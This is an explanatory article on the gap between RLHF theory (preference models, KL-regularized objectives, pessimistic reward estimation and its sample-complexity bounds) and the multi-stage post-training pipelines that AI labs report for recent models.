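# The gap between the training algorithms alignment theory analyzes and those AI labs use

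## How preference training works and what a theoretical guarantee says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates text by sampling one token at a time. A model that has only learned to predict web text may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. RLHF and related methods turn such a model into an assistant. They are also among the main practical tools of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend.

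Theorists who study preference training prove that a certain algorithm, given enough data of a certain kind, ends up close to the best possible result. To make proofs possible, they study algorithms and problems simpler than the ones AI labs work with, and it is an open question how many of their theorems hold for the models people use. Answering it requires some familiarity with both the training procedure and how such theorems are proved.

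### The training pipeline

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned to predict large amounts of text. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability the model gives to each token in examples of good answers. The fine-tuned model then writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person judges which is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

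The comparisons serve to train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score. To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the reward. Only the difference in rewards matters. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred 88% of the time. Developers often build the reward model by adding a layer that outputs a single number to the fine-tuned model. They then train it to make the observed choices as likely as possible under the formula. Comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward, because adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Rafailov and colleagues show that this ambiguity is harmless, because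 the shift doesn't change the best policy either.

In the last stage, policy optimization, the model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model is called a "policy" in this role, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early example from 2022, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage, according to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When a program can check the answer, as with a unit test or a known solution, developers can use a verifiable reward instead of a reward model.

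### The objective and its exact solution

A reward model is reliable only for responses resembling those it learned from. A policy that chases its score without restraint will wander off to where the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving a reference policy, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and E is an average over both. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when π and π_ref are the same and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly the formula penalizes that difference.

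This KL-regularized objective has an exact solution:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π_best, gives each response a probability equal to its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this formula into the objective shows why it is the maximum. For each prompt, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_best). The first term does not depend on the policy π, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_best.

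Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and only three responses are possible: a vague one (A), a passable one (B) and an excellent one (C).

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Weight at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.25 | Best policy at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, vague | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.4% |
| B, passable | 1 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 39% | 13.65 | 8.4% |
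| C, excellent | 2 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 21% | 149.05 | 91.2% |

For C at β = 1 the weight is 0.05 × e² ≈ 0.37. The three weights add up to 1.75, so C's probability is 0.37/1.75, or 21%. With this higher penalty the vague answer remains the most likely one, even though the objective has reached its maximum. Cutting β to 0.25 raises C's multiplier from e² ≈ 7.4 to e⁸ ≈ 2,981, and C becomes the most likely response. The average reward is 0.35 under the reference policy, 0.81 at β = 1 and 1.91 at β = 0.25, while the divergence from the reference grows from zero to 0.25 and then to 2.5. Because the formula multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, a response that starts at zero probability stays there, however good it is.

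Developers still need a training algorithm because they can't compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of exactly 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation. Developers instead draw samples and adjust the network's weights in small steps. The formula describes the maximum of the objective, but it doesn't show whether a given algorithm gets close to that maximum or how long that takes. Much of the theory addresses these two questions.

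### Bandits, decision processes and two families of algorithms

The simplest mathematical model of the last stage is a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a prompt, picks one whole response, and receives one reward, which ends the episode. A more general model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, rewards and a rule for how each action leads to the next state. A contextual bandit is an MDP that lasts one step. When text generation is modeled token by token, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state.

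Treating a whole response as one action is less of a distortion than it may seem. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) defend it in *The Importance of Online Data* because the model's own choices are the only source of randomness between tokens. This defense is weaker for a model that runs code or searches the web partway through a response, because the next state then also depends on what the code or search returns.

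Theorists also need to limit what the learner has to learn. In a tabular setting, each state or response has its own parameter, like the rows of the table above, so the learner can't apply experience with one response to another. For 100-token responses, that means 10⁴⁷⁰ parameters per prompt. In a linear setting, the analyst describes each prompt and response by d known numbers, called features, and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner then has to find only d weights, which also apply to responses it has never seen. A softmax-linear policy makes each response's probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. This is a rough model of training only the last layer of a network.

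Algorithms come in two broad families. A value-based method estimates how much future reward each state or action leads to, and then acts on the estimates. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters directly, in whatever direction raises the expected reward. The algorithms that made RLHF popular for language models, PPO and GRPO among them, are policy-gradient methods, though PPO also trains a value estimate as an aid. The ancestor of these is REINFORCE, whose gradient fits on one line:

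∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]

J is the expected reward and θ stands for the policy's parameters. In practice, the algorithm samples responses, computes the change in parameters that would make each response more likely, and weights that change by that response's reward.

In the tabular case of the wine stain example, each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its own parameter. The formula's push on that parameter is then the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. At the reference policy, where the average reward is 0.35, the push is −0.245 for A, +0.163 for B and +0.083 for C. The excellent answer, C, gets about half the push of the passable one, B, because it is rare. If the reward is one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, a batch of samples with no correct answers gives no push.

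### Reading a guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a theorem that is typical enough to learn from. Stated informally, with probability at least 1 − δ the policy they train falls short of the best one by an amount of order

√((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons and d the number of features.

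The class of problems here is contextual bandits in which people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The algorithm fits a reward to a fixed set of comparisons, then picks responses pessimistically, using a lower estimate of the reward that marks down responses the data hardly represent. A theorem about this algorithm applies only to this algorithm. In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without the pessimism.

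Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the known features. This is an instance of realizability, the assumption that the learner can represent the true function. If the features recorded only length and politeness while the raters cared about accuracy, no choice of weights would be right, and more data would not help. The theorem also requires coverage, meaning that the dataset must adequately represent the responses a good policy would give.

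Solving the formula for the number of comparisons gives the sample complexity, which is how many comparisons suffice for a stated error ε. It is about (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d is the number of features and 1 − δ is the confidence level, so halving the error takes four times as much data. With 4,096 features, an error of 0.1 and 99% confidence, about 410,000 comparisons suffice if the constant factor is 1. Informal statements leave this constant out, and poor coverage can make it very large.

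Interpreting such a theorem requires knowing how it measures error and whether it gives an upper or a lower bound. Zhu and colleagues compare their policy with one that always picks the response with the highest true reward. Song and colleagues instead define the best policy as the one that maximizes the KL-regularized objective, which includes the penalty. The table's policy at β = 1 is optimal by Song and colleagues' definition, but it does poorly by Zhu and colleagues' measure because its average reward is only 0.81 out of a possible 2. An upper bound such as the one above holds for every problem in the class, while a lower bound can be proved with a single bad example. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a bandit problem on which REINFORCE provably needs exponentially many steps. This rules out a guarantee that REINFORCE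 is fast on every problem in the class, but it doesn't show how often real training runs into such a case.

### Two meanings of coverage

Song and colleagues measure a fixed dataset's coverage by the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts x and responses y, where π is the policy and μ is the distribution that the dataset's responses came from. A value of 20 means that the policy gives some response 20 times as often as the data source did. Global coverage limits this ratio for every policy, while local coverage limits it only for policies within a stated divergence of the reference policy.

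Huang and colleagues define a model's response coverage as the average over prompts of 1/π(best responses|x), which is the expected number of samples needed to get a best response to prompt x. Smaller is better. Hard prompts dominate the average. For example, a model that gives a best response half the time on one prompt and once in a hundred on another has a response coverage of (2 + 100)/2 = 51 over the two prompts.

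Either measure can be small while the other is very large. The model in the table writes the excellent answer 5% of the time, so its response coverage on that prompt is 20. Suppose the comparisons came from an older model that never wrote that answer. Then the ratio for a policy that always gives it is infinite, and a tabular learner cannot tell from the data that the answer is the best. Yet anyone who can score fresh samples from the model will find it after about 20 tries. Now suppose experts wrote half the responses in the dataset and always gave the excellent answer. The ratio for the same policy is only 2. But if the model produces that answer once in 10,000 attempts, an algorithm that learns from the model's own samples will almost never see it.

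Global data coverage is very hard to achieve for language. Among 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, at least one must have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less under any data source, so a policy that always gave that response would have a ratio of at least 10⁴⁷⁰. The definition includes this response even though it may well be gibberish. Local coverage is a milder requirement, but Song and colleagues concede that the ratio can still be exponentially large.

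### Three ways a guarantee can fail to transfer

Even a correct theorem may not help predict how a deployed model will behave. The model may have been trained with a different algorithm from the one analyzed, an assumption may be false, or the bound may be too loose to be useful.

Even a small change to the algorithm can take a training run outside the proof. The derivation of the policy gradient requires every response to come from the current policy. Large training systems generate text on some machines while they update the weights on others, so responses often come from weights that are slightly out of date. Even with identical weights, the generation and training software can compute different probabilities for the same token. For this reason, Lambert describes recent results with language models as "slightly outside of the theoretical proofs". Huang and colleagues call the versions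 of PPO and GRPO they analyze "stylized"; among other changes, these use raw rewards where the originals use estimates of how far a response beats the average. A small departure may well be harmless, but showing that takes a further argument or an experiment.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a false assumption in their own analysis. It holds the features fixed for simplicity, whereas InstructGPT's developers could keep training them while learning the reward. The Bradley–Terry model may be another false assumption. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of rewards can reproduce their choices, because A would have to score higher than itself. A few such cycles in a large dataset might do little harm, but a theorem that assumes there are none can't be used to estimate how much.

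A bound can also hold for the exact algorithm in use, with every assumption met, and still be useless as a prediction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is lower by R wins only about one in e^R comparisons, so it can take that many comparisons to see it win once. For R = 10, that is about 22,000. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) is an attempt to remove a factor of this kind.

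Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how well theoretical bounds match practice outside language. They took 155 environments from Atari games, a set of procedurally generated games and simple grid worlds, and listed every state so that they could compute the bounds exactly. In the worst case, the number of steps needed grows as the number of actions raised to the power of the episode length. With 4 actions and 50 moves, that is about 3 × 10³¹ steps. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 95 of the 155 environments. The earlier bounds they tested correlated poorly with where PPO succeeded.

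They then found a property that did track success. In 80 of those 95 environments, it was optimal to choose whichever action would lead to the most reward if all later moves were random. Bounds built on a generalization of this property followed PPO's performance more closely than the older bounds did. So loose bounds can sometimes be tightened, at least in deterministic games with at most 18 actions per move.

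## What labs report about how they train

Whether a theorem applies to the models people use depends on how developers trained those models, and outsiders have to rely on what the developers disclose. A method counts as deployed here only if the developer of a released model says it used the method to train that model. This excludes guesses based on a model's behavior and algorithms that a lab has published but may never have used in a product. Developers differ in how much they disclose about post-training, the stages after a model learns from web text. Some release every dataset and checkpoint, while Google describes the post-training method of one 2026 model family in two sentences.

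### From PPO to recipes with many stages

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 with the pipeline that RLHF theory usually starts from. The last stage used PPO, which reuses samples and clips large changes in probability. Meta departed from this pipeline in 2023 with Llama 2. It trained several versions of the chat model, most of them with only rejection sampling. In this method, the model writes several responses to a prompt and then trains on the one the reward model scores highest. For the last version, Meta added PPO after rejection sampling.

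Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) without PPO. In each of six rounds, it trained the model on responses selected by rejection sampling and then applied DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. Meta's researchers had tried PPO and reported that DPO needed less computing power and produced models that followed instructions better.

Reinforcement learning became central again with models that reason at length before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, appeared in January 2025. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, DeepSeek began with a small round of supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned again on the best outputs of the resulting model and finished with more reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen3 went through a similar sequence, with a middle stage that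 combined its reasoning and ordinary chat modes. Both companies used GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, argue that progress now depends more on how training stages fit together than on any single objective. This is a problem for theory, because a theorem usually concerns one objective and takes its starting point as given, while in these pipelines each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. For example, the fine-tuning data largely determines how often the model already answers correctly when reinforcement learning begins.

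### Training experts and merging them

DeepSeek describes a different arrangement in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on two models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. The company first trains a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each expert gets supervised fine-tuning on material from its domain and then reinforcement learning with GRPO. DeepSeek also trains separate experts for different amounts of reasoning, using different length penalties and context windows. It then trains a single student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and training moves its token probabilities toward those of more than ten expert teachers.

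GRPO trained the experts that serve as teachers, whereas the weights DeepSeek released come from a final stage whose objective contains no reward. A proof that GRPO reaches a high reward could apply to each expert, but extending it to the released model would require a further argument that the student keeps what the experts learned. DeepSeek chose this design because, it writes, mixing domains in a reinforcement learning stage often reduces performance, as does averaging the weights of several models. Its previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, went through such a mixed stage.

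The rewards have changed too. For tasks that a program can check, DeepSeek uses rules and test cases. For other tasks, it no longer trains a separate reward model, and the model that writes the responses also judges them against written rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both its writing and its judging. DeepSeek reports that this requires only a small set of human annotations. But the theorems assume a contextual bandit, in which the reward function stays fixed while the policy learns.

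Other developers have adopted similar designs. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, describes training five coding experts by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then combining them by on-policy distillation. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, writes in the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) that it used reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains and at several levels of reasoning effort. According to a secondary account by Diogenes / Oratis, *Kimi K3 — Research Notes*, Moonshot began with supervised fine-tuning, then trained nine experts (one for each combination of domain and effort level), and finally distilled from all of them. Another secondary account, Rots's *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (2026), lists the same nine experts and adds a generative reward model, meaning a language model that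 writes out its judgments.

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes one joint reinforcement learning stage in real and synthetic environments, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes extending joint training to images. Moonshot and DeepSeek both later moved from one shared reinforcement learning stage to experts and distillation.

Kimi K2's optimizer was neither PPO nor GRPO. Moonshot carried it over from the earlier Kimi K1.5. For each sampled response, the loss is

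(r(x, y) − r̄(x) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_old(y|x)))²

where r̄(x) is the average reward of the responses sampled for prompt x, and π_old is the policy that wrote them. This is close to the textbook objective. If π_old serves as the reference policy, the exact solution of the KL-regularized problem satisfies r − β log Z = β log(π_best/π_old), so the loss would be zero at that solution if r̄ were equal to β log Z. In the wine stain example r̄ is about 0.35, while β log Z is 0.56 at β = 1 and 1.27 at β = 0.25. The substitution is therefore rougher when the penalty is weak.

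*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models and is unrelated to Kimi K2. For the largest, with 375 billion parameters, the team reversed the usual order by running reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning. They applied reinforcement learning directly to the model that had finished its text training, producing five experts, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. They merged the experts by combining their weights, which took a few minutes, and then used supervised fine-tuning to repair the remaining weaknesses. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and fine-tuning took 8.6. The model's last training objective was to imitate examples, on about 330 billion tokens.

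The training method also depended on the model's size. Long training on agent tasks made the two mid-sized dense models, with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, prone to repeating themselves, so the team added a short stage of preference training on pairs taken from the models' own repetitive outputs. In the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on mathematics caused entropy collapse, meaning that the model's outputs lost nearly all their variety. The team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding, and finished with distillation from several teacher models. A guarantee for the method that trained the largest model would not cover the smaller models, although all six share a name.

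### Several objectives for one model

*GLM-5* (2026) describes how the company Z.ai trained a single model in five stages: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for reasoning, reinforcement learning for agent tasks, a general stage for correctness and style, and on-policy distillation. The last stage uses the model's own earlier checkpoints as teachers, because training on a new goal tends to erode skills learned for the previous one.

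For the reasoning stage, Z.ai used GRPO with 32 responses per prompt and a reward based on whether each response was right or wrong. It removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Without the penalty, the reference policy no longer appears in the objective, and the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. GRPO's clipping still limits how far each update can go, but it does not change the optimum. Results about the KL-regularized optimum, such as those of Song and colleagues, therefore do not apply to the objective used in this stage.

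Z.ai chose mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, solved rarely or never, but that stronger models from other companies could solve. But GRPO gets no signal from a problem when every response in the group fails. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, all 32 responses in a group fail about 72% of the time. This stage therefore depends on supervised fine-tuning to first raise the model's success rate on hard problems.

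The basic policy gradient assumes that responses come from the current policy, which can be true in one stage of training and false in the next. Z.ai writes that it trained GLM-5 entirely on-policy in the reasoning stage. Agent tasks take so long that processors would sit idle waiting for the slowest to finish, so in that stage the company ran generation and training separately, accepted responses from older weights, and used clipping to limit the resulting bias. It also ran into a low-level software problem of a kind that theorists don't study. GLM-5 selects which earlier tokens to attend to, and when the software's selections could differ between identical runs, performance fell drastically after a few training steps.

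*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete public record of a pipeline that combines DPO with reinforcement learning. The team, led by the Allen Institute for AI, released its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. It trained both the reasoning version (Think) and the chat version (Instruct) with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a modified GRPO, mostly on verifiable rewards. The team saw gains at each stage for the reasoning version. It also ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates and other settings, whereas a convergence theorem typically describes one run with a prescribed step size. Post-training took about 9 of the roughly 56 days needed to produce the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

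Ettinger and colleagues also trained a third version, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Few released models are closer to the setting theorists study when they analyze policy gradients starting from a pretrained model. The group built RL-Zero because most open experiments start from models whose earlier training data is secret. If that data included the test questions, even a meaningless reward can appear to work as well as a correct one. Researchers can check Olmo 3's training data for those questions.

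Some developers train in fewer stages. JetBrains used supervised fine-tuning and then a variant of GRPO for the coding model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). Every prompt had an answer that a program could check, so the company did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". Zhu and colleagues' theorem addresses the problem of estimating a reward from human comparisons, which this pipeline does not require.

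### Google's open models

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models. In 2025, it reported training Gemma 3 by distillation from a larger teacher, followed by reinforcement learning based on three of its own methods. BOND trains a policy to imitate the best of several samples, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages the weights of several policies. Google's account of this training does not mention PPO or GRPO. The rewards came from human feedback, code execution and known answers to math problems.

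The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives far less detail on the subject. Google writes that it used "a similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3", apart from a new mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Google names no algorithm for teaching that mode, and readers can only assume that BOND, WARM and WARP still had a part in the training. The report is more specific about hardware and compression, giving the number of chips for each model, from 4,096 to 12,288, and the number of bits per weight in the compressed versions.

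### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say about their flagships

The companies behind the leading closed models say more about the kinds of training they use than about the algorithms. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI says it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to think before they answer. Its December 2024 paper on deliberative alignment gives more detail about safety training for the earlier o-series. OpenAI fine-tuned those models on answers that reason about a written safety policy, then applied reinforcement learning with a judge model that could read the policy. When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it described their post-training as similar to that of its closed model o3, again without naming the algorithm.

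In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits as techniques it used. Constitutional AI is its method of having a model critique and compare responses according to written principles. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 mentions supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, with rewards from both verifiable checks and generative judges. It says changes to the reinforcement learning algorithm made longer training more stable, but does not specify the changes.

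These three documents leave out most of what someone would need to apply a theorem. They don't name the policy-gradient algorithm, specify whether a KL penalty keeps the model near a reference policy, or describe the sequence of reinforcement learning stages in detail. All three companies have since released newer models.

The table below collects the main pipelines. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning.

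| Model | Date | Stages | Optimizer after SFT | Source of reward | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | SFT, RL | PPO | Human comparisons | Closed |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | SFT, rejection sampling, RL | Rejection sampling, PPO | Human comparisons | Weights |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Six rounds of SFT and DPO | Rejection sampling, DPO | Human comparisons | Weights |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | GRPO | Checks, later also reward models | Weights |
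| Gemma 3 | 2025 | Distillation, RL | Based on BOND, WARM and WARP | Reward models, code tests, known answers | Weights |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | SFT, joint RL | Squared-error policy loss | Checks, the model's own judgments | Weights |
| Olmo 3 Think | 2025 | SFT, DPO, RL | DPO, modified GRPO | Preference pairs, checks, a judge for chat | Weights, data, code |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Includes RL | Not named | Not itemized | Closed |
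| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | Includes human feedback and Constitutional AI | Not named | People, AI judgments based on principles | Closed |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | SFT, reward modeling, RL | Not named | Checks, generative judges | Closed |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | SFT, three RL stages, distillation | Modified GRPO, on-policy distillation | Checks, reward models, judges | Weights |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | SFT and RL for each expert, distillation | GRPO, on-policy distillation | Checks, the model's own judgments | Weights |
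| Gemma 4 | 2026 | "Similar" to Gemma 3, plus a reasoning mode | Not named | Not named | Weights |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | SFT, nine RL experts, distillation | RL, on-policy distillation | Includes a generative reward model | Weights |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 2026 | Five RL experts, weight merging, SFT | RL before SFT | Verifiers | Weights, data, code |

### How far the open record reaches

Most of these rows describe models with public weights, and people rate the best closed models higher. Google reproduces part of the ranking from Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. On June 19, 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM 5.1, ranked 15th. Claude Fable 5, in first place, led GLM 5.1 by only 33 points, so it would win about 55% of direct comparisons under the usual Elo formula.

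These close scores do not settle whether closed labs train in much the same way, because different algorithms can produce similar scores, as Meta showed when it dropped PPO for Llama 3. Several open-weight developers have arrived at similar pipelines, which might mean that the design is what works. Their agreement is weaker evidence than independent discovery would be, because they read each other's reports. Z.ai builds on GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced, and DeepSeek took on-policy distillation from earlier publications.

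The closed flagship models of 2025 were probably trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources, since their developers say so, but anything more specific is a guess. Of the three developers, only Google names the reinforcement learning methods used on its open models, and those were its own rather than GRPO, which the Chinese labs use.

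## Learning the reward: linear estimates with pessimism, and neural judges

Every reinforcement learning stage in these pipelines needs a way to score responses. Theorists best understand the case where scores are learned from a fixed set of human comparisons, as they were for InstructGPT. Their main result is that training should discount the estimated scores wherever there are few relevant comparisons. Developers have since added AI judges, written rubrics and automatic checks, but few report applying such a discount.

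### How a good estimate leads to a bad policy

In the linear setting of Zhu and colleagues, the learner fits the d feature weights by maximum likelihood, finding the weights that make the raters' choices most probable. Zhu and colleagues prove that as comparisons accumulate, the estimate approaches the true weights in the directions of feature space that the comparisons explored.

A policy that trusts the estimate may move in the other directions. In the wine stain example, suppose a fourth response, D, has a true reward of 1 and raters compared it only once, with the excellent response C. D wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the likelihood keeps rising as D's estimated reward rises, so the fit gives D the highest reward allowed. A policy that picks the top score then always answers with D and loses 1 point each time. Since this happens 27% of the time, the expected loss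 is 0.27. A million more comparisons among A, B and C would not change that. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses on which the same strategy has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. In their simulations of it, with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size, the estimate converged but the policy stayed bad.

Their remedy is pessimistic maximum likelihood. The learner keeps every set of weights that is plausible given the data and rates each policy by the worst of them:

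pessimistic value of π = θ̂ · (φ̄ − v) − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ̄ − v)‖

In this formula, θ̂ is the vector of estimated weights, φ̄ is the average features of the policy's responses, and Σ is the covariance of the feature differences in the comparisons. The small number λ keeps the matrix invertible, and f is the width of the plausible set. The first term is the ordinary estimate. The second is a deduction that grows when the policy's responses lie in directions the comparisons hardly cover. Because comparisons reveal only differences, the learner measures features relative to a reference vector v. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as v. A response like D, with one lucky win, gets a large deduction, so the policy picks C. On the four-response problem, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

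### Putting numbers into the bound

The informal version of this guarantee left out two factors. With them, the loss is at most of order

Λ · e^(2H·R_max) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

H is the number of steps in an episode, which is 1 when a whole response counts as one action. R_max is the largest absolute reward per step. Λ measures coverage. If raters compare the best response only with the reference response, and do so in a share q of all comparisons, Λ is 1/√q. A share of 1% therefore makes the bound ten times as large as a share of 100% would.

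With H = 1, R_max = 5, 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons, 99% confidence, and Λ and the constant factor both set to 1, the square root is 0.20 and e^10 is about 22,000, so the bound is roughly 4,460. But rewards between −5 and 5 can't differ by more than 10, so even a policy that always chose the worst response would lose at most 10. The bound is about 450 times that, and it falls below 10 only at around 20 billion comparisons. Zhu and colleagues give a smaller factor, e^(R_max), in their lemma for one-step problems, and use the doubled exponent for longer episodes and nonlinear rewards. The doubled exponent is the right one when two rewards can differ by 10, though even the smaller factor would give a bound of about 30.

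The exponential factor comes from lopsided comparisons. When one response is 10 points better, it wins almost every time, so raters' choices are weak evidence of whether the gap is 10 or 12. The proof must cover the case where all the comparisons are this lopsided. If every compared pair were within 1 point, in both the true and the estimated rewards, the factor would be about 5 and the bound about 1. Developers who compare responses of similar quality are probably closer to this case, but the theorem doesn't give them a smaller bound.

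This bound is too loose to use for deciding how many comparisons to buy. The way it scales with Λ, d and n is more trustworthy, because Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order Λ√(d/n), which no algorithm can beat on every problem in the class. Poor coverage and a large number of features therefore make the problem harder for any method. Zhu and colleagues describe their method as optimal up to a constant factor, and in the example that factor includes the 22,000. The looseness also doesn't change the fact that, on the same problem with the same data, only one of the two strategies keeps failing however many comparisons are collected.

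### More general rewards, and a bound without the dimension

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) replaces the weighted sum with any class of reward functions, such as neural networks. Its algorithm keeps every function in the class whose log-likelihood on the data is within a set margin of the best. It then looks for the policy that most improves on the responses in the data, judging each policy by whichever of these functions gives it the smallest improvement. If the class contains the true reward, the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. It is also, with high probability, at least as good as whatever produced the responses in the data.

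The amount of data this guarantee requires depends on a measure of the size of the function class instead of the number of features. For linear rewards, this measure is again about d. For neural networks, such measures typically grow with the number of weights, so a reward model with a billion weights might replace the 4,096 in the requirement with a billion. The exponential factor remains. Zhan and colleagues also show that coverage has to hold for whole responses. A policy that is 1.1 times as likely as the data source to choose each token is about 13,800 times as likely to write a given 100-token response, and in the worst case the amount of data needed grows with the larger number.

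The second step is also computationally hard in general, according to Zhan and colleagues, who suggest turning the limit on plausible functions into a penalty term. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes another method as intractable with general function classes. That method subtracts explicit uncertainty penalties, each defined as the largest disagreement between two plausible functions. Zhu and colleagues give a bound for nonlinear rewards, but it includes a term for the reward function's curvature that does not shrink as the learner collects more comparisons. They leave removing that term as an open problem.

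Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that the learner can look up the true reward of any response to its n training prompts, so it doesn't have to estimate the reward. They ask how well the trained policy does on new prompts. The reward is linear, and the policy has the form of the exact solution to the KL-regularized objective. Their proof uses algorithmic stability, the idea that if replacing one training prompt barely changes the outcome, the policy can't have depended much on the particular prompts.

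Their coverage assumption is milder than those in much earlier work. The features of any response to any prompt must split into a part that lies in the space spanned during training and a remainder of size at most order 1/n. Under this assumption, the loss is of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithms, and doesn't depend explicitly on the number of features d. However, d may still affect the loss through the constant, which depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest spread of the features in the directions seen. Li and colleagues extend the result to gradient ascent, with an extra error of T^(−1/4) after T steps, and to stochastic gradient ascent, with an extra error of T^(−1/8). Matching the n^(−1/2) rate then takes n² steps for gradient ascent and n⁴ for stochastic gradient ascent, which for 1,000 prompts is a million and a trillion steps, respectively.

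Li and colleagues conclude that RLHF can learn policies that generalize from limited feedback. However, their theorem assumes the rewards are known, so it covers limited prompts rather than limited feedback. The theorem fits mathematics problems with checkable answers better than it fits human comparisons, although a linear reward is a crude description of either. Their experiments are simulations with 24 and 32 features.

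| Result | Data | Main assumptions | Algorithm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, plain estimate | n comparisons | Linear reward, Bradley–Terry choices | Maximum likelihood, then the top-scoring response | At least 0.1 on one problem, for every n > 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues, pessimistic | n comparisons | The same, plus coverage of the best policy | Lower confidence bound on each policy's value | Λ · e^(2H·R_max) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) |
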